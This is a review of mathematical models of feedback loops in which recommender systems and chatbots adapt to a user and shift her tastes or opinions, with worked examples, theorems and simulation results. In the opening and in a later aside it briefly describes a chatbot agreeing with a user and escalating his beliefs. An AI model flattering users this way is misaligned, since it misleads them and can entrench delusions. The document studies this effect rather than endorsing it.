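# Feedback loops between one user and a recommending or advising system: what the dynamical models predict

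## What is the feedback loop, and what does a model of it contain?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few articles, videos or products from a large stock to show a particular person. Streaming services, online shops and social media feeds all use them, and a chatbot does something similar when it fits a reply to the person who wrote to it. These systems adapt to people's clicks, viewing time, purchases and messages. But what people see also slightly changes their tastes or opinions, and they then click and write differently. Together, these two influences form a feedback loop. Since the late 2010s, researchers in machine learning and control engineering have modeled this loop with equations to find out how a person's tastes and opinions change over time.

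A reader is mildly in favour of a congestion charge that her city is debating. Her news feed shows her an article that supports the charge, and she clicks on it. The software records the click and ranks supportive articles higher, so the next day she sees two. Reading them makes her slightly more favourable, which makes her more likely to click on the next one. The same thing can happen in conversation. A man tells a chatbot that he may have found an error in a famous theory, and the chatbot agrees. His next message is bolder, and the chatbot then replies to that bolder message.

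This story could end in fanaticism, or the reader could become slightly more receptive to the charge and stay there. The outcome depends on quantities that the story doesn't include.

### The parts of a model

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) puts many such models into a common form. In outline, a model has to specify the user state, which is the quantity it tracks in the person, such as an interest, an opinion, a set of tastes or a degree of belief. It also needs a rule for choosing what to show, based on whatever the system has stored about the user, and a user response, such as a click, some minutes of viewing or a message. Finally, it needs two update equations, one for how the shown item changes the user and one for how the response changes what the system has stored.

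The user's state is distinct from her response, and the system has access only to the response. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019), for example, the user's opinion can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but the news aggregator counts only her clicks on articles for and against.

Dean and colleagues give a small example with one viewer and one video service. The viewer has an attention span x, the service chooses a video of quality y, and she watches for a time equal to x times y. Her next attention span is half the old one, plus y. If every video has quality 1, her attention span settles at 2, and she watches for 2 units of time. If the service then cuts the quality to one half, her viewing time first falls to 1 unit. Her attention span then shrinks towards 1, and her viewing time settles at half a unit, a quarter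 of the original. A model that treated her attention span as fixed would predict only the fall to 1 unit, and so would miss a third of the total loss.

Many models update the system's estimate of the user but keep the user fixed, and Dean and colleagues exclude these models from their survey. People also find things without the system's help, so the simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) includes choices that users make on their own from items they already know.

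### Closed loops, open loops and places to rest

The reader and her feed form a closed loop because what the feed shows changes her, and her changed responses alter what it shows later. If her responses had no effect on the feed, the loop would be open. A printed newspaper, for example, may well shift its readers' views, but its editor prepares the next edition without knowing which pages any one reader lingered on.

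Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort closed loops by whether the system's decision changes the person or only the record of the person. For example, what a feed offers affects viewing time even if the viewer's interests stay the same. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform where users' true interests stayed fixed and the software began by underestimating some of them. The record became more accurate until the error had almost disappeared, so some feedback loops are beneficial. Because the record can change when the person doesn't, a change in someone's click history is weak evidence that the person has changed, which makes these models harder to test on platform data.

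A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if small departures from it shrink, as they do for a marble at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if they grow, as they do for a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl. The loop converges if the user's state approaches a fixed point or ends up fluctuating around one.

A loop can have more than one stable fixed point. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a user whose opinion x lies between 0 and 1. Each item moves her a fraction α of the way towards its stance r, so her next opinion is (1 − α)x + αr. The system shows items with r = 1 whenever x is above 0.5, and items with r = 0 otherwise. A user who starts at 0.51 therefore moves towards 1, and one who starts at 0.49 towards 0. If α is 0.01, each covers half the remaining distance in about 70 items.

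These two people begin almost in agreement and end as far apart as the scale allows. Neither can come back, because the system never shows them anything that would move them past the middle. This is lock-in, where the loop keeps the user in one of several possible end states, and leaving it is impossible or takes very long. When De Pasquale and colleagues had the system pick its stance at random one time in five, opinions stopped short of the extremes and fluctuated there.

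The remaining term is cumulative drift, the distance between the user's state after many interactions and a stated baseline. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) measures drift from the user's initial interest. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) measures it from the state the user would have settled into with no recommendations. If the whole city warms to the congestion charge after a successful trial, the reader would have moved without any feed, so her distance from where she started would overstate the feed's effect on her.

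### A teaching example

The following example is only for teaching, and its numbers come from no measurement. Let x be the reader's view of the congestion charge, where 0 is indifference and 1 is the strongest support that anyone prints. She starts at x0, say 0.2. The feed works out x exactly from her clicks and shows her an article at g times x. At g = 1 the feed mirrors her, and above 1 it runs ahead of her, with articles somewhat keener than she is. Each article moves her a fraction k of the way towards it. Meanwhile her older convictions, her friends and the rest of her life pull her a fraction a of the way back towards x0. Her next view is

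x' = x + k(gx − x) + a(x0 − x).

Why would a feed run ahead of its reader? De Pasquale and colleagues take engagement to be proportional to x times r. On that measure, a user who leans even slightly to one side gives the best return on the most extreme item on that side. (They add that real engagement is messier, since people also click on things that enrage them.)

To find the fixed point, set x' equal to x. The push from the feed, k(g − 1)x, must then equal the pull back, a(x − x0), and rearranging gives

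x* = a·x0 / (a + k(1 − g)).

If d is the denominator, subtracting x* from both sides of the update rule shows that each interaction multiplies the distance to x* by 1 − d. The fixed point is therefore stable when d is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, but nudges of realistic size keep d far below that.

Suppose k = 0.01 and a = 0.005. With g = 1.3, the denominator is 0.002 and the reader's view settles at 2.5 times x0, moving from 0.2 to 0.5. It covers half of the remaining distance about every 350 interactions. The table gives her view for several values of g, in multiples of x0.

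| g | Resting point | After 100 interactions | After 1,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.27 | 2.30 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 1.38 | 3.53 |
| 1.5 | none | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| 1.6 | none that is stable | 1.63 | 11.30 |

At g = 1.5 there is no finite resting point. The feed's amplification exactly cancels the growth of the pull, and every interaction adds another 0.005 times x0. At g = 1.6 the formula gives a fixed point at −5 times x0, on the opposite side of the issue, but it is unstable, and the reader moves away from it faster and faster. Mariano and Frasca prove a similar result for their much larger model, which has many users and topics. If the system's reward for engagement is too large relative to its penalties, opinions can grow without bound.

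After 100 interactions, the reader has moved by 27 per cent at g = 1.3 and by 50 per cent at g = 1.5. A noisy experiment could easily miss that difference, yet the loop eventually settles at g = 1.3 and never does at g = 1.5. As g rises towards the threshold, the loop goes further but takes longer to settle. At g = 1.4 the half-life is about 690 interactions, twice what it is at g = 1.3.

With these numbers, the assumption that the feed knows x exactly slightly affects how fast her view drifts, but not how far. Suppose instead that the feed estimates her view and moves that estimate only a tenth of the way towards the true value at each step. At g = 1.3, the half-life rises from about 350 to about 390 interactions, but the resting point and the threshold of 1.5 stay the same.

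The supply of content matters more. Articles can only be so strong, and on this scale the strongest sits at 1. With g = 1.5, the feed runs out of stronger material once the reader's view passes 0.67. From then on she sees the same strongest articles every day, so her view again has a resting point, at about 0.73, though this is far from 0.2.

Pagan and colleagues make this point in general terms. Engineers call feedback positive, or reinforcing, when it amplifies a disturbance, and negative, or balancing, when it damps one. A limit of this kind, which engineers call saturation, can stabilise a reinforcing loop. Pagan and colleagues write that positive feedback is certain to cause instability only in linear systems. This seems too strong even for linear systems if "positive" describes the feed's own contribution. At g = 1.3 the rule is linear and the feed amplifies the reader's leaning at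 every step, but the loop still settles because the pull towards her starting view outweighs the amplification.

For comparison, open the loop. Let the feed push the reader by a constant amount c at every interaction, whatever she clicks on:

x' = x + c + a(x0 − x).

The pull back grows as she moves away, until it equals the push and the drift stops at c/a. If c is 0.003 times x0, equal to the first push in the closed loop at g = 1.3, the drift in the open loop stops at 0.6 times x0. In the closed loop it reaches 1.5 times x0, two and a half times as far, because each movement makes the next article stronger. The open loop also has no threshold, since any constant push, however hard, leads to a finite resting point as long as a is above zero.

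Without the pull back (a = 0), the gap between the loops is even wider. A constant push of 0.003 times x0 adds up and takes the reader to 4 times x0 after 1,000 interactions, while the closed loop multiplies her view by 1.003 each time and takes her to 20 times x0. If the feed nudges her only once and the pull back is restored (a = 0.005), half of the effect is gone after about 140 interactions. A nudge of the same size can therefore fade, add up or compound, so its effect can't be predicted from its size alone. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a related condition for conversations with chatbots, where the influence of delusional messages accumulates if each one arrives before the influence of the last has faded.

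### Where the models came from

People worried about the loop before anyone wrote equations for it. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, trace the worry to 1996, when Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson warned of "cyberbalkanisation", the division of the internet into groups with narrow interests whose members filter out whatever challenges them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein then wrote about echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions like their own and grow surer of them. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, about software that selects what people see. Jiang and colleagues use "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure reinforces an interest, and "filter bubble" only for the system's narrowed selection. Rossi and colleagues first circulated their model in 2018, and Davidson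 and Ye count it among the first to model the closed loop between a recommender and a single user. It has an anchored reader, much like the one above, who always feels some pull towards her starting view. The model that Jiang and colleagues published in 2019 need not contain any such pull.

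## When does repeated exposure push an interest without limit?

Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in each item with a separate number, μ. An item can be a single video or a whole category, so the reader in the teaching example would have one number for articles that support the charge, another for football and another for recipes. The number is positive for things she likes and negative for things she dislikes, and it has no upper or lower limit. When the system shows her an item, she clicks on it or passes it over, and only her interest in that item changes.

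The distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ measures how far a user's interests have moved from their starting point after t steps. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each interest. The interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance exceeds every bound at some step (lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞). They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance also stays beyond each bound from some step onwards (lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞). Interests that are only weakly degenerate can move a distance of 100 and return to their starting point any number of times.

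### One item, shown again and again

To study the user apart from the recommender, the paper first considers a single item that the system shows at every step. In the simplest version, chance plays no part and her next interest is

μ' = (1 + k)μ + b.

The fixed point is μ̄ = −b/k. This is the rule from the teaching example with k in place of −d, so when k lies between −2 and 0 her interest again settles at μ̄. If k is above 0, her distance from the fixed point grows exponentially, upwards if she starts above μ̄ and downwards if she starts below it. At k = 0.01 it doubles about every 70 showings. If k is below −2, her interest swings ever more widely around the fixed point. (At exactly −2 she alternates between two values, and at exactly 0 she moves by b each time. Jiang and colleagues set these cases aside as having probability zero.)

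In practice nobody knows the user's true update rule, as Jiang and colleagues concede, and real clicks are partly a matter of luck. The paper's two main theorems therefore let chance into the update:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ),

where ξₜ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and f can be almost any function. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the next step is at most x when her interest is μ.

By Theorem 1, the user's interest is weakly degenerate if two conditions hold. First, there must be a level μ° such that interest at or above μ° always has some chance of rising, and interest at or below μ° always has some chance of falling. In symbols, F(μ, 0) < 1 for μ ≥ μ° and F(μ, 0) > 0 for μ ≤ μ°. Second, F must be continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, which rules out sudden jumps in these chances.

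The proof starts with an arbitrary bound B. By continuity, there is a single small number ρ such that, whenever the user's interest is between −B and B, it has a probability of at least ρ of moving outwards by at least ρ. About B/ρ such moves in a row take it past the bound. Such a run is very unlikely, but its probability never falls below a fixed positive value, and there are infinitely many chances for it to happen, so it eventually does.

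The theorem doesn't require outward steps to be likely. For example, a total that rises by 0.01 when a fair coin lands heads and falls by 0.01 when it lands tails meets the conditions. The total eventually passes any bound, but it also keeps returning to its starting value.

Theorem 2 also requires that no step exceed some fixed size, and that the average step f̄(μ) point away from zero and stay above some minimum size when μ is far from zero. That is, for some ρ > 0, f̄(μ) must be above ρ for all large enough μ and below −ρ for all low enough μ. Her interest then goes to plus or minus infinity.

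The proof splits each step into its average and a random remainder. Over many steps the remainders average out to zero, but the average part pushes the user's interest outward by at least ρ every time. Once the interest is far enough out, it therefore has a better than even chance of never returning. If it does return, Theorem 1 implies that it will move far out again. The interest could avoid growing without limit only by returning forever, and because each return has a less than even chance, the probability of that is zero.

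In both theorems, the system shows the item whatever the user does, so the loop is open, yet her interest still becomes unbounded. Unlike the reader in the teaching example, she need not feel any pull back, and each click raises her interest, which makes the next click more likely. This self-reinforcement is the "echo chamber" half of the paper's distinction. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the recommender can only slow or speed up the process, provided that it keeps showing the item forever.

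### Does every interest in the simulation run away?

For their simulation, Jiang and colleagues used 100 items, five of which appear at each step. One run lasts 5,000 steps, and they averaged the main comparison over 30 runs. The user clicks on an item with probability

φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)),

which is 0.5 at an interest of 0 and 0.73 at an interest of 1. This makes μ the log-odds of a click, the logarithm of the probability of clicking divided by the probability of not clicking. (A model of a user talking to an agreeable chatbot has the same kind of random walk, with the log-odds of a belief in place of the log-odds of a click.) A click changes her interest by δ, and a refusal changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and her starting interests lie between −1 and 1.

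The paper says that, by Theorem 2, every item's interest goes to plus or minus infinity. The published equations don't bear this out for about half of the items. The average step is

f̄(μ) = δ(2φ(μ) − 1).

When δ is positive, the expected change in her interest points away from zero, and its size approaches δ as her interest gets far from zero, so Theorem 2 applies. When δ is negative, a click lowers her interest and a refusal raises it. Above zero she clicks more often than not, so her interest tends to fall, and below zero it tends to rise, which keeps it around zero.

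Near zero, each showing pulls her interest back by a fraction |δ|/2 of its distance from zero, which reduces the variance of her interest by a fraction of about |δ|. The random step adds δ² to the variance. These two effects balance when the variance equals |δ|, so for δ = −0.01 the standard deviation is about 0.1, and her probability of clicking stays between 0.45 and 0.55 about 95 per cent of the time.

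Such an item still meets the conditions of Theorem 1, because a step in either direction always has a nonzero chance. Its interest will therefore eventually exceed any bound. But at δ = −0.01, the expected number of showings before it reaches 1 is more than 10²². An interest can therefore be weakly degenerate and still stay where it is for as long as anyone could observe it.

The mistake barely affects the comparison of algorithms, since most of them soon drop items that the user clicks on only half the time. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, avoid the problem by drawing the step size only from between 0 and 0.01. A click then always raises interest, and Theorem 2 covers every item that the system keeps showing.

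Items with positive δ also show lock-in. At δ = 0.01, if a user's interest in an item starts at 0.2, it has about a 98 per cent chance of rising without limit; if it starts at −0.2, it has about the same chance of falling without limit. The direction is in real doubt only when her interest starts close to zero. Once it reaches 1, the chance that it ever returns to 0 is below one in 10²⁰, even if the system shows the item forever.

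### Five ways of choosing what to show

The paper compares five recommenders. Two, UCB (upper confidence bound) and Thompson sampling, are standard bandit algorithms. They learn which options give the highest reward as they use them. The two "oracles" have information that no real system has. The table lists all five from fastest to slowest, where speed is the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ divided by the number of steps. The last column gives the range of the axis on which the paper plots the interests over 5,000 steps.

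| Algorithm | How it picks five items | Range of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The largest values of δ | −60 to 60 |
| Oracle | The highest true interests at that moment | −10 to 50 |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record, then takes the highest draws | −10 to 50 |
| UCB | Unseen items first, then the highest click rate plus a bonus for items with few showings | −5 to 40 |
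| Random | Any five, with equal chances | −3 to 3 |

Random ignores the user's clicks, so it serves as a baseline without a closed loop. It shows each item about once every 20 steps, or 250 times in a run, which can move an interest by at most 2.5. With a closed loop, an algorithm that settles on the same five items shows each of them up to 5,000 times, 20 times as often as Random, and can move an interest by up to 50. Jiang and colleagues found that UCB and Thompson sampling both narrowed quickly to the five items that the user's clicks had reinforced most, although neither algorithm has access to her interests or to δ.

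The Optimal Oracle drives interests in both directions because it ignores whether the user likes the item. If her interest in one of the five fastest items starts at −0.5, she mostly refuses it. Each refusal lowers her interest further, and the algorithm keeps showing the item. The paper describes this algorithm as also maximising long-term clicks, which can't be right here. About half of the fastest items start below zero, and nearly all of those end up with a click probability close to 0, so roughly half of the Optimal Oracle's recommendations would get almost no clicks. The plain Oracle moves her interests less but earns more clicks, because it ends up with five items that she clicks on almost every time.

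### Why a little noise speeds things up

To test how a recommender's accuracy affects the runaway growth of a user's interests, Jiang and colleagues added random noise between −ε and ε to the Oracle's scores and ran it for 20,000 steps. Every noise level they tried made interests grow faster than no noise did, although one would expect a less accurate recommender to push the user more slowly. Among the noisy versions, more noise did slow the growth.

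The plain Oracle settles on its items too early. It starts with the items the user initially likes most. Those with negative δ sink towards zero and drop out, but any with positive δ keep their places, however slowly they rise. Five positive items picked without regard to speed have an average δ of about 0.005, while the five fastest of 100 average about 0.0094. Noise gives the fast items some early showings, after which they overtake the slow ones.

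After that, noise matters less and less. An item whose interest leads another's by more than 2ε scores higher whatever the noise. At ε = 5 the required lead is 10, which the items whose interest grows fastest build up in roughly 1,000 showings. At ε = 20 the required lead is 40, which takes about 4,000 showings, and until then the algorithm spreads its recommendations over many items.

Exploration (showing items other than the current best guess) can thus slow the user's drift or help the system find whatever moves her fastest. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) studied a different type of bandit algorithm, with users whose preferences move towards whatever it recommends. They found that algorithms that explore less can polarise preferences. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' comparison among noisy Oracles, but not with their comparison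 between an Oracle without noise and one with some.

### Can new items stop it?

If runaway interest requires endless repetition, a system could avoid it by limiting how often it repeats each item, which requires a supply of new items. Enlarging a fixed stock at best delays the runaway. Jiang and colleagues tried stocks of 10 to 10,000 items and found that larger stocks slowed the runaway under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling but sped it up under both oracles, which had more fast items to choose from. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show each item once.

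They then let the stock grow, to 100 + 5·t^η items after t steps. At η = 0 it never grows, at η = 0.5 it grows with the square root of time, and at η = 1 it gains five items per step, the same number the system shows at each step. The largest change in any interest over 10,000 steps, averaged over 10 runs, behaved as follows.

| Algorithm | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and Optimal Oracle | keeps growing | keeps growing |
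| Thompson sampling | keeps growing | stops |
| UCB | nearly stops | stops |
| Random | stops | stops |

New items don't hinder the Oracle because they arrive with interests between −1 and 1, so they can't displace its five favourites once those have passed 1. The Optimal Oracle does replace an item when a faster one arrives, but this happens less and less often, so it still recommends its favourites for long runs.

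UCB always shows unseen items first. At η = 1, five new items arrive for every five it shows, so it never repeats an item and no interest can move by more than 0.01. At η = 0.5, it shows each item about 83 times on average over the run. Even after 83 showings, its bonus for rarely shown items is above 0.5, which is large compared with a click rate that can't exceed 1, so it still spreads its choices widely.

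Thompson sampling has no such rule. An item with 1,000 clicks and no refusals gets a draw close to 0.999, and an untested item gets a higher draw about once in 1,000 tries. A few hundred untested items therefore rarely displace the favourite, but several thousand usually include some that do.

Under Random, repeated exposure slows down but never stops. At η = 0.5, an item from the original hundred still appears about 128 times in 10,000 steps and about 1,840 times in a million. Even at η = 1, it appears about 6 times in 10,000 steps and 11 times in a million, and the count keeps rising. By Theorem 2, interest in an item with positive δ would therefore still change without limit, but this would take longer than a user's lifetime.

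The paper concludes that the stock of items must grow at least in proportion to time. This holds for items of the runaway kind, because with slower growth the items' runs would have to get longer and longer without limit, and the largest interest would grow without limit too. The paper's own reason is that some item would otherwise have to appear infinitely often, but that isn't strictly true, because a system could retire each item after a long but finite run.

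### How large is the change in behaviour?

In this model, users with interests of 5 and 50 behave almost identically, because an interest of 5 already gives a click probability of 0.993. Ignoring luck, a user's interest in an item with δ = 0.01 develops as follows from a starting value of 0.2.

| Showings | Interest | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
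| 500 | 2.06 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 6.79 | 0.999 |
| 5,000 | 46.8 | 1.000 |

Almost all of the growth in her interest happens after the first 1,000 showings, by which time almost all of the change in her behaviour has already happened. An experimenter who saw only her clicks would conclude that she had converged. The paper makes a related point in a remark on scale, which extends the definition of degeneracy to interests confined to a bounded interval. On such a scale, an interest is degenerate if it comes arbitrarily close to an end of the interval, so "without limit" means that nothing stops her short of always clicking or never clicking.

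Even going from clicking on an item half the time to always clicking on it is a large change. The model gives a mechanism for such a change and shows that a small initial leaning can decide its direction. It can't predict how large the change would be in a real person, or how long it would take, because Jiang and colleagues chose the step of up to 0.01 for the simulation and didn't estimate it from data. Halving δ doubles every time listed in the table.

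They tested their theory on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and the result depended on which stand-in for interest they used. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop on MovieLens data for 20 rounds and found that users' profiles moved steadily away from their original mix of genres. They add that only the system's record of users' tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

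Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that unbounded interest in one type of content is an implausible prediction. They also doubt any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content with probability close to 1, so measuring clicks instead of interest doesn't fully answer their objection. In their model, as in the teaching example, each showing moves the user's interest a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the item. The steps therefore shrink, and endless showings of one item never move her interest past that item. They prove that preferences stay bounded under any sequence of recommendations, even when they combine this effect with two others from psychology.

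Early data may not distinguish models in which each exposure has a constant effect from models in which the effect slowly shrinks. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment on pictures of made-up products, where each extra showing raised viewers' ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Thirty such increases would span the whole scale, so the effect must eventually fade, but ratings from the first few showings would look much the same under either kind of model.

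Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, also criticise the model for assuming that every item appears infinitely often and for treating items as unrelated, although real recommenders infer a person's response to one item from her response to similar ones. The first criticism applies more to the theorems than to the simulation, in which five specific algorithms choose the items. The second is valid, and Jiang and colleagues list it as a limitation themselves.

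In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, the system's estimate of the user's tastes is a vector that gets longer at every step, so it never stops changing. But a quantity can increase forever and stay below a ceiling, as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on does. The researchers also assume that the push from repeated exposure fades once an opinion is firm. By their formula, the push is more than 5,000 times weaker at a score of 3 than at a score of 1, so the growth could be too slow for anyone to notice.

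The runaway also depends on the user never losing interest for reasons of her own and never tiring of what she sees. Khritankov and Pilkevich tested two departures from this. Adding unbiased noise to her interest at each step slowed the growth but didn't stop it. Giving her a small chance q, at each step, of dropping the interest and starting again from a random value did limit it. If the system keeps showing the same items, her average interest then stays below 0.005 × (1/q − 1). If she starts again once in 100 steps on average, the ceiling is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 0.62. If she does so once in 1,000 steps, the ceiling is about 5, which is enough for near-certain clicking.

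## Where does the loop settle when the user is anchored to a starting view?

A constant pull towards a starting view can also keep a user from drifting without limit, and Rossi and colleagues give their user such a pull. Her opinion o lies between −1 and 1. For the reader of the congestion charge articles, −1 would be complete opposition and 1 complete support. Her anchor, o₀, is the view she starts with, and it never changes. Every article takes one of two positions, p = 1 or p = −1, and after receiving one her next opinion is

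o' = αo₀ + βo + γp.

Because the weights α (anchor), β (memory) and γ (article) add up to 1, the rule can be written as o' = o + γ(p − o) + α(o₀ − o). This is the teaching example with γ in place of k and α in place of a. The only difference is in the articles, which no longer get stronger as the reader's view does. The recommender chooses only which side they take.

The user clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½·o·p, where o is her opinion and p is the article's position (+1 if supportive, −1 if opposing). When her opinion is 0.30, she has a 65 per cent chance of clicking on a supportive article and a 35 per cent chance of clicking on an opposing one. The article changes her opinion whether or not she clicks.

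The recommender starts by showing one article from each side, in random order. After that, it compares the share of each side's articles that the user has clicked on since the beginning. It shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε. If the shares are equal, it picks at random. At ε = 0.5 every choice is random, so the loop is open.

### Two resting opinions

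Suppose the supportive side stays ahead. The average position of the articles is then (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. Putting this in place of p and setting o' equal to o gives her average resting opinion:

o₊ = (αo₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

If the opposing side stays ahead, the articles pull the other way:

o₋ = (αo₀ − γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

Random articles average out to zero and leave her at αo₀/(α + γ). Rossi and colleagues measure the recommender's effect from there and call it the opinion distortion:

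±γ(1 − 2ε) / (α + γ).

The memory weight β appears in none of these formulas. Each article multiplies her average distance from the resting opinion by β, so β sets how quickly she approaches it. The resting opinion depends on how strongly the anchor pulls relative to the articles, so halving both pulls leaves it unchanged.

The paper's main simulations use 0.15 for α and γ, 0.70 for β and 0.05 for ε. With these values, a reader with an anchor of 0.30 has the following prospects.

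| | Supportive side ahead | Opposing side ahead | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting opinion | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| Change from the anchor | +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Distortion | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Expected click rate | 0.77 | 0.635 | 0.50 |

A random feed would have moved the reader halfway to neutral, because half of its articles oppose the charge. Her distance from her starting view therefore understates the supportive feed's effect.

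These are averages, and her opinion varies more in a single run. After a long series of supportive articles, her opinion is close to 0.65. One opposing article lowers it to 0.35, and two more supportive ones bring it about halfway back. No ordinary headline moves anyone that much, but the resting points are the same with more realistic numbers. If α and γ are each 0.005 and β is 0.99, one opposing article lowers her opinion from 0.65 to 0.64, and she needs about 69 articles instead of two to move halfway to a resting point.

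Once one side is permanently ahead, the user's clicks no longer affect what she sees. An editor with no data on her who printed supportive articles 95 per cent of the time would shift her opinion just as far. Feedback affects the outcome only before then, by determining which side gets ahead.

### Which side gets ahead?

For the opposing side to stay ahead, she has to click on opposing articles more often than on supportive ones, so her resting opinion on that side must be below zero. By the formula for o₋, this requires an anchor below (γ/α)(1 − 2ε). The same argument applies in reverse to the supportive side. Both outcomes are therefore possible when

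|o₀| < (γ/α)(1 − 2ε),

and a user with a stronger anchor than this ends up on her own side. In the worked case the band reaches 0.9 in both directions, so even a reader who starts at 0.8 could finish at −0.05. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10 it reaches only 0.45. Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 21 anchors at those weights, and the two kinds of outcome appeared where the band predicts them.

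Inside the band, chance in the first few clicks can determine where the loop settles. For the reader at 0.30, the click rule implies that after the two opening articles the opposing side leads with a probability of about 13 per cent and the supportive side with a probability of 41 per cent. Otherwise the two are level. An opposing lead can disappear, as it does in one of the published runs. But while it lasts, nearly every article makes her less supportive and so more likely to click on the next opposing one.

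If she settles at −0.30, she clicks on 65 per cent of opposing articles and 35 per cent of supportive ones. Her taste then matches the recommender's early mistake, so its record of her is correct and measuring her present taste more accurately wouldn't help.

β affects which of the two resting points the reader is likely to reach, though it doesn't change the points themselves. With β = 0.99, a reader who receives mostly opposing articles remains mildly supportive for about the first 69 of them. During that time she clicks more readily on the supportive articles that come up, which gives the recommender many chances to correct its record. A slowly changing reader is therefore less likely to end up on the side opposite her starting view.

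Rossi and colleagues calculate the two sides separately because no reader ends up at their average. A reader with an anchor of zero is equally likely to end at 0.45 or −0.45. Averaging the opinions of many such readers would therefore show no effect, even though each had moved almost halfway to an extreme.

They also report that most simulated opinions end up more extreme than they began. They measure extremity by distance from neutral, which hides some of the largest changes. The reader who goes from 0.30 to −0.30 has moved twice as far as the one who goes from 0.30 to 0.60, but counts as no more extreme than before. A reader who goes from 0.40 to −0.25 counts as more moderate.

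### Why clicks and distortion rise together

On the supportive side, the expected click rate is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)o₊. Personalisation raises this rate by showing the user more of what she would have clicked on anyway, and by changing her opinion so that the same articles suit her better.

In the worked case, the rise in click rate can be split between better matching and the change in the reader's opinion. With random articles, her opinion averages 0.15 and her click rate is 0.50. If her opinion stayed at 0.15 and the feed became 95 per cent supportive, her click rate would rise to 0.5675. It actually rises to 0.77, so three quarters of the gain comes from the change in her opinion. Opposing articles would lower her click rate to 0.4325 if her opinion stayed at 0.15, but because they change her mind, it rises to 0.635.

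Write D for the distortion and G for the gain in click rate over random articles. Combining the formulas gives

G = ½(α/γ)o₀D + ½((α + γ)/γ)D².

Changing the exploration rate ε moves the platform along this curve, but the shape of the curve depends only on the user. For the reader at 0.30 it is G = 0.15D + D², which gets steeper as the distortion D grows. Near zero distortion, another 0.01 of it adds 0.0015 to the click rate. At a distortion of 0.45, the same increase adds about 0.0105, seven times as much. A platform that optimises only for clicks therefore gains the most from the last bit of personalisation.

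| Exploration rate ε | Resting opinion, supportive side | Click rate | Resting opinion, opposing side | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.825 | −0.35 | 0.675 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.635 | −0.15 | 0.545 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.525 | none | none |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | none | none |

The opposing resting point disappears at ε = 0.35. At that rate, the supportive feed's articles have an average position of 0.30, so the reader also settles exactly at her anchor. She would no longer risk settling on the opposing side or drift from her starting view, but the gain in clicks would shrink from 0.27 to 0.045.

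In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, noise can speed up the drift by uncovering faster-drifting items. That can't happen here because there are only two kinds of article, and more exploration always reduces distortion.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Rossi and colleagues defend two-sided articles by pointing out that news outlets often take partisan positions. Davidson and Ye tested the assumption in a simulation of 500 anchored users. With two extreme stances on offer, opinions polarised strongly. With between three and nine evenly spaced stances, polarisation fell below its starting level, and with 11 or more it changed little. They also report a 2023 model by Lanzetti and colleagues in which articles could take any stance and the distribution of opinions stayed the same. (Individuals can trade places without changing a distribution, so this is weak evidence about any one of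 them.)

The fall in polarisation doesn't apply to a single user, because it occurred when one neutral item became popular with everybody and the recommender gave popularity half the weight in its ranking. When Davidson and Ye offered 11 stances and reduced that weight, so that each feed depended mainly on its own user's record, opinions again became more extreme.

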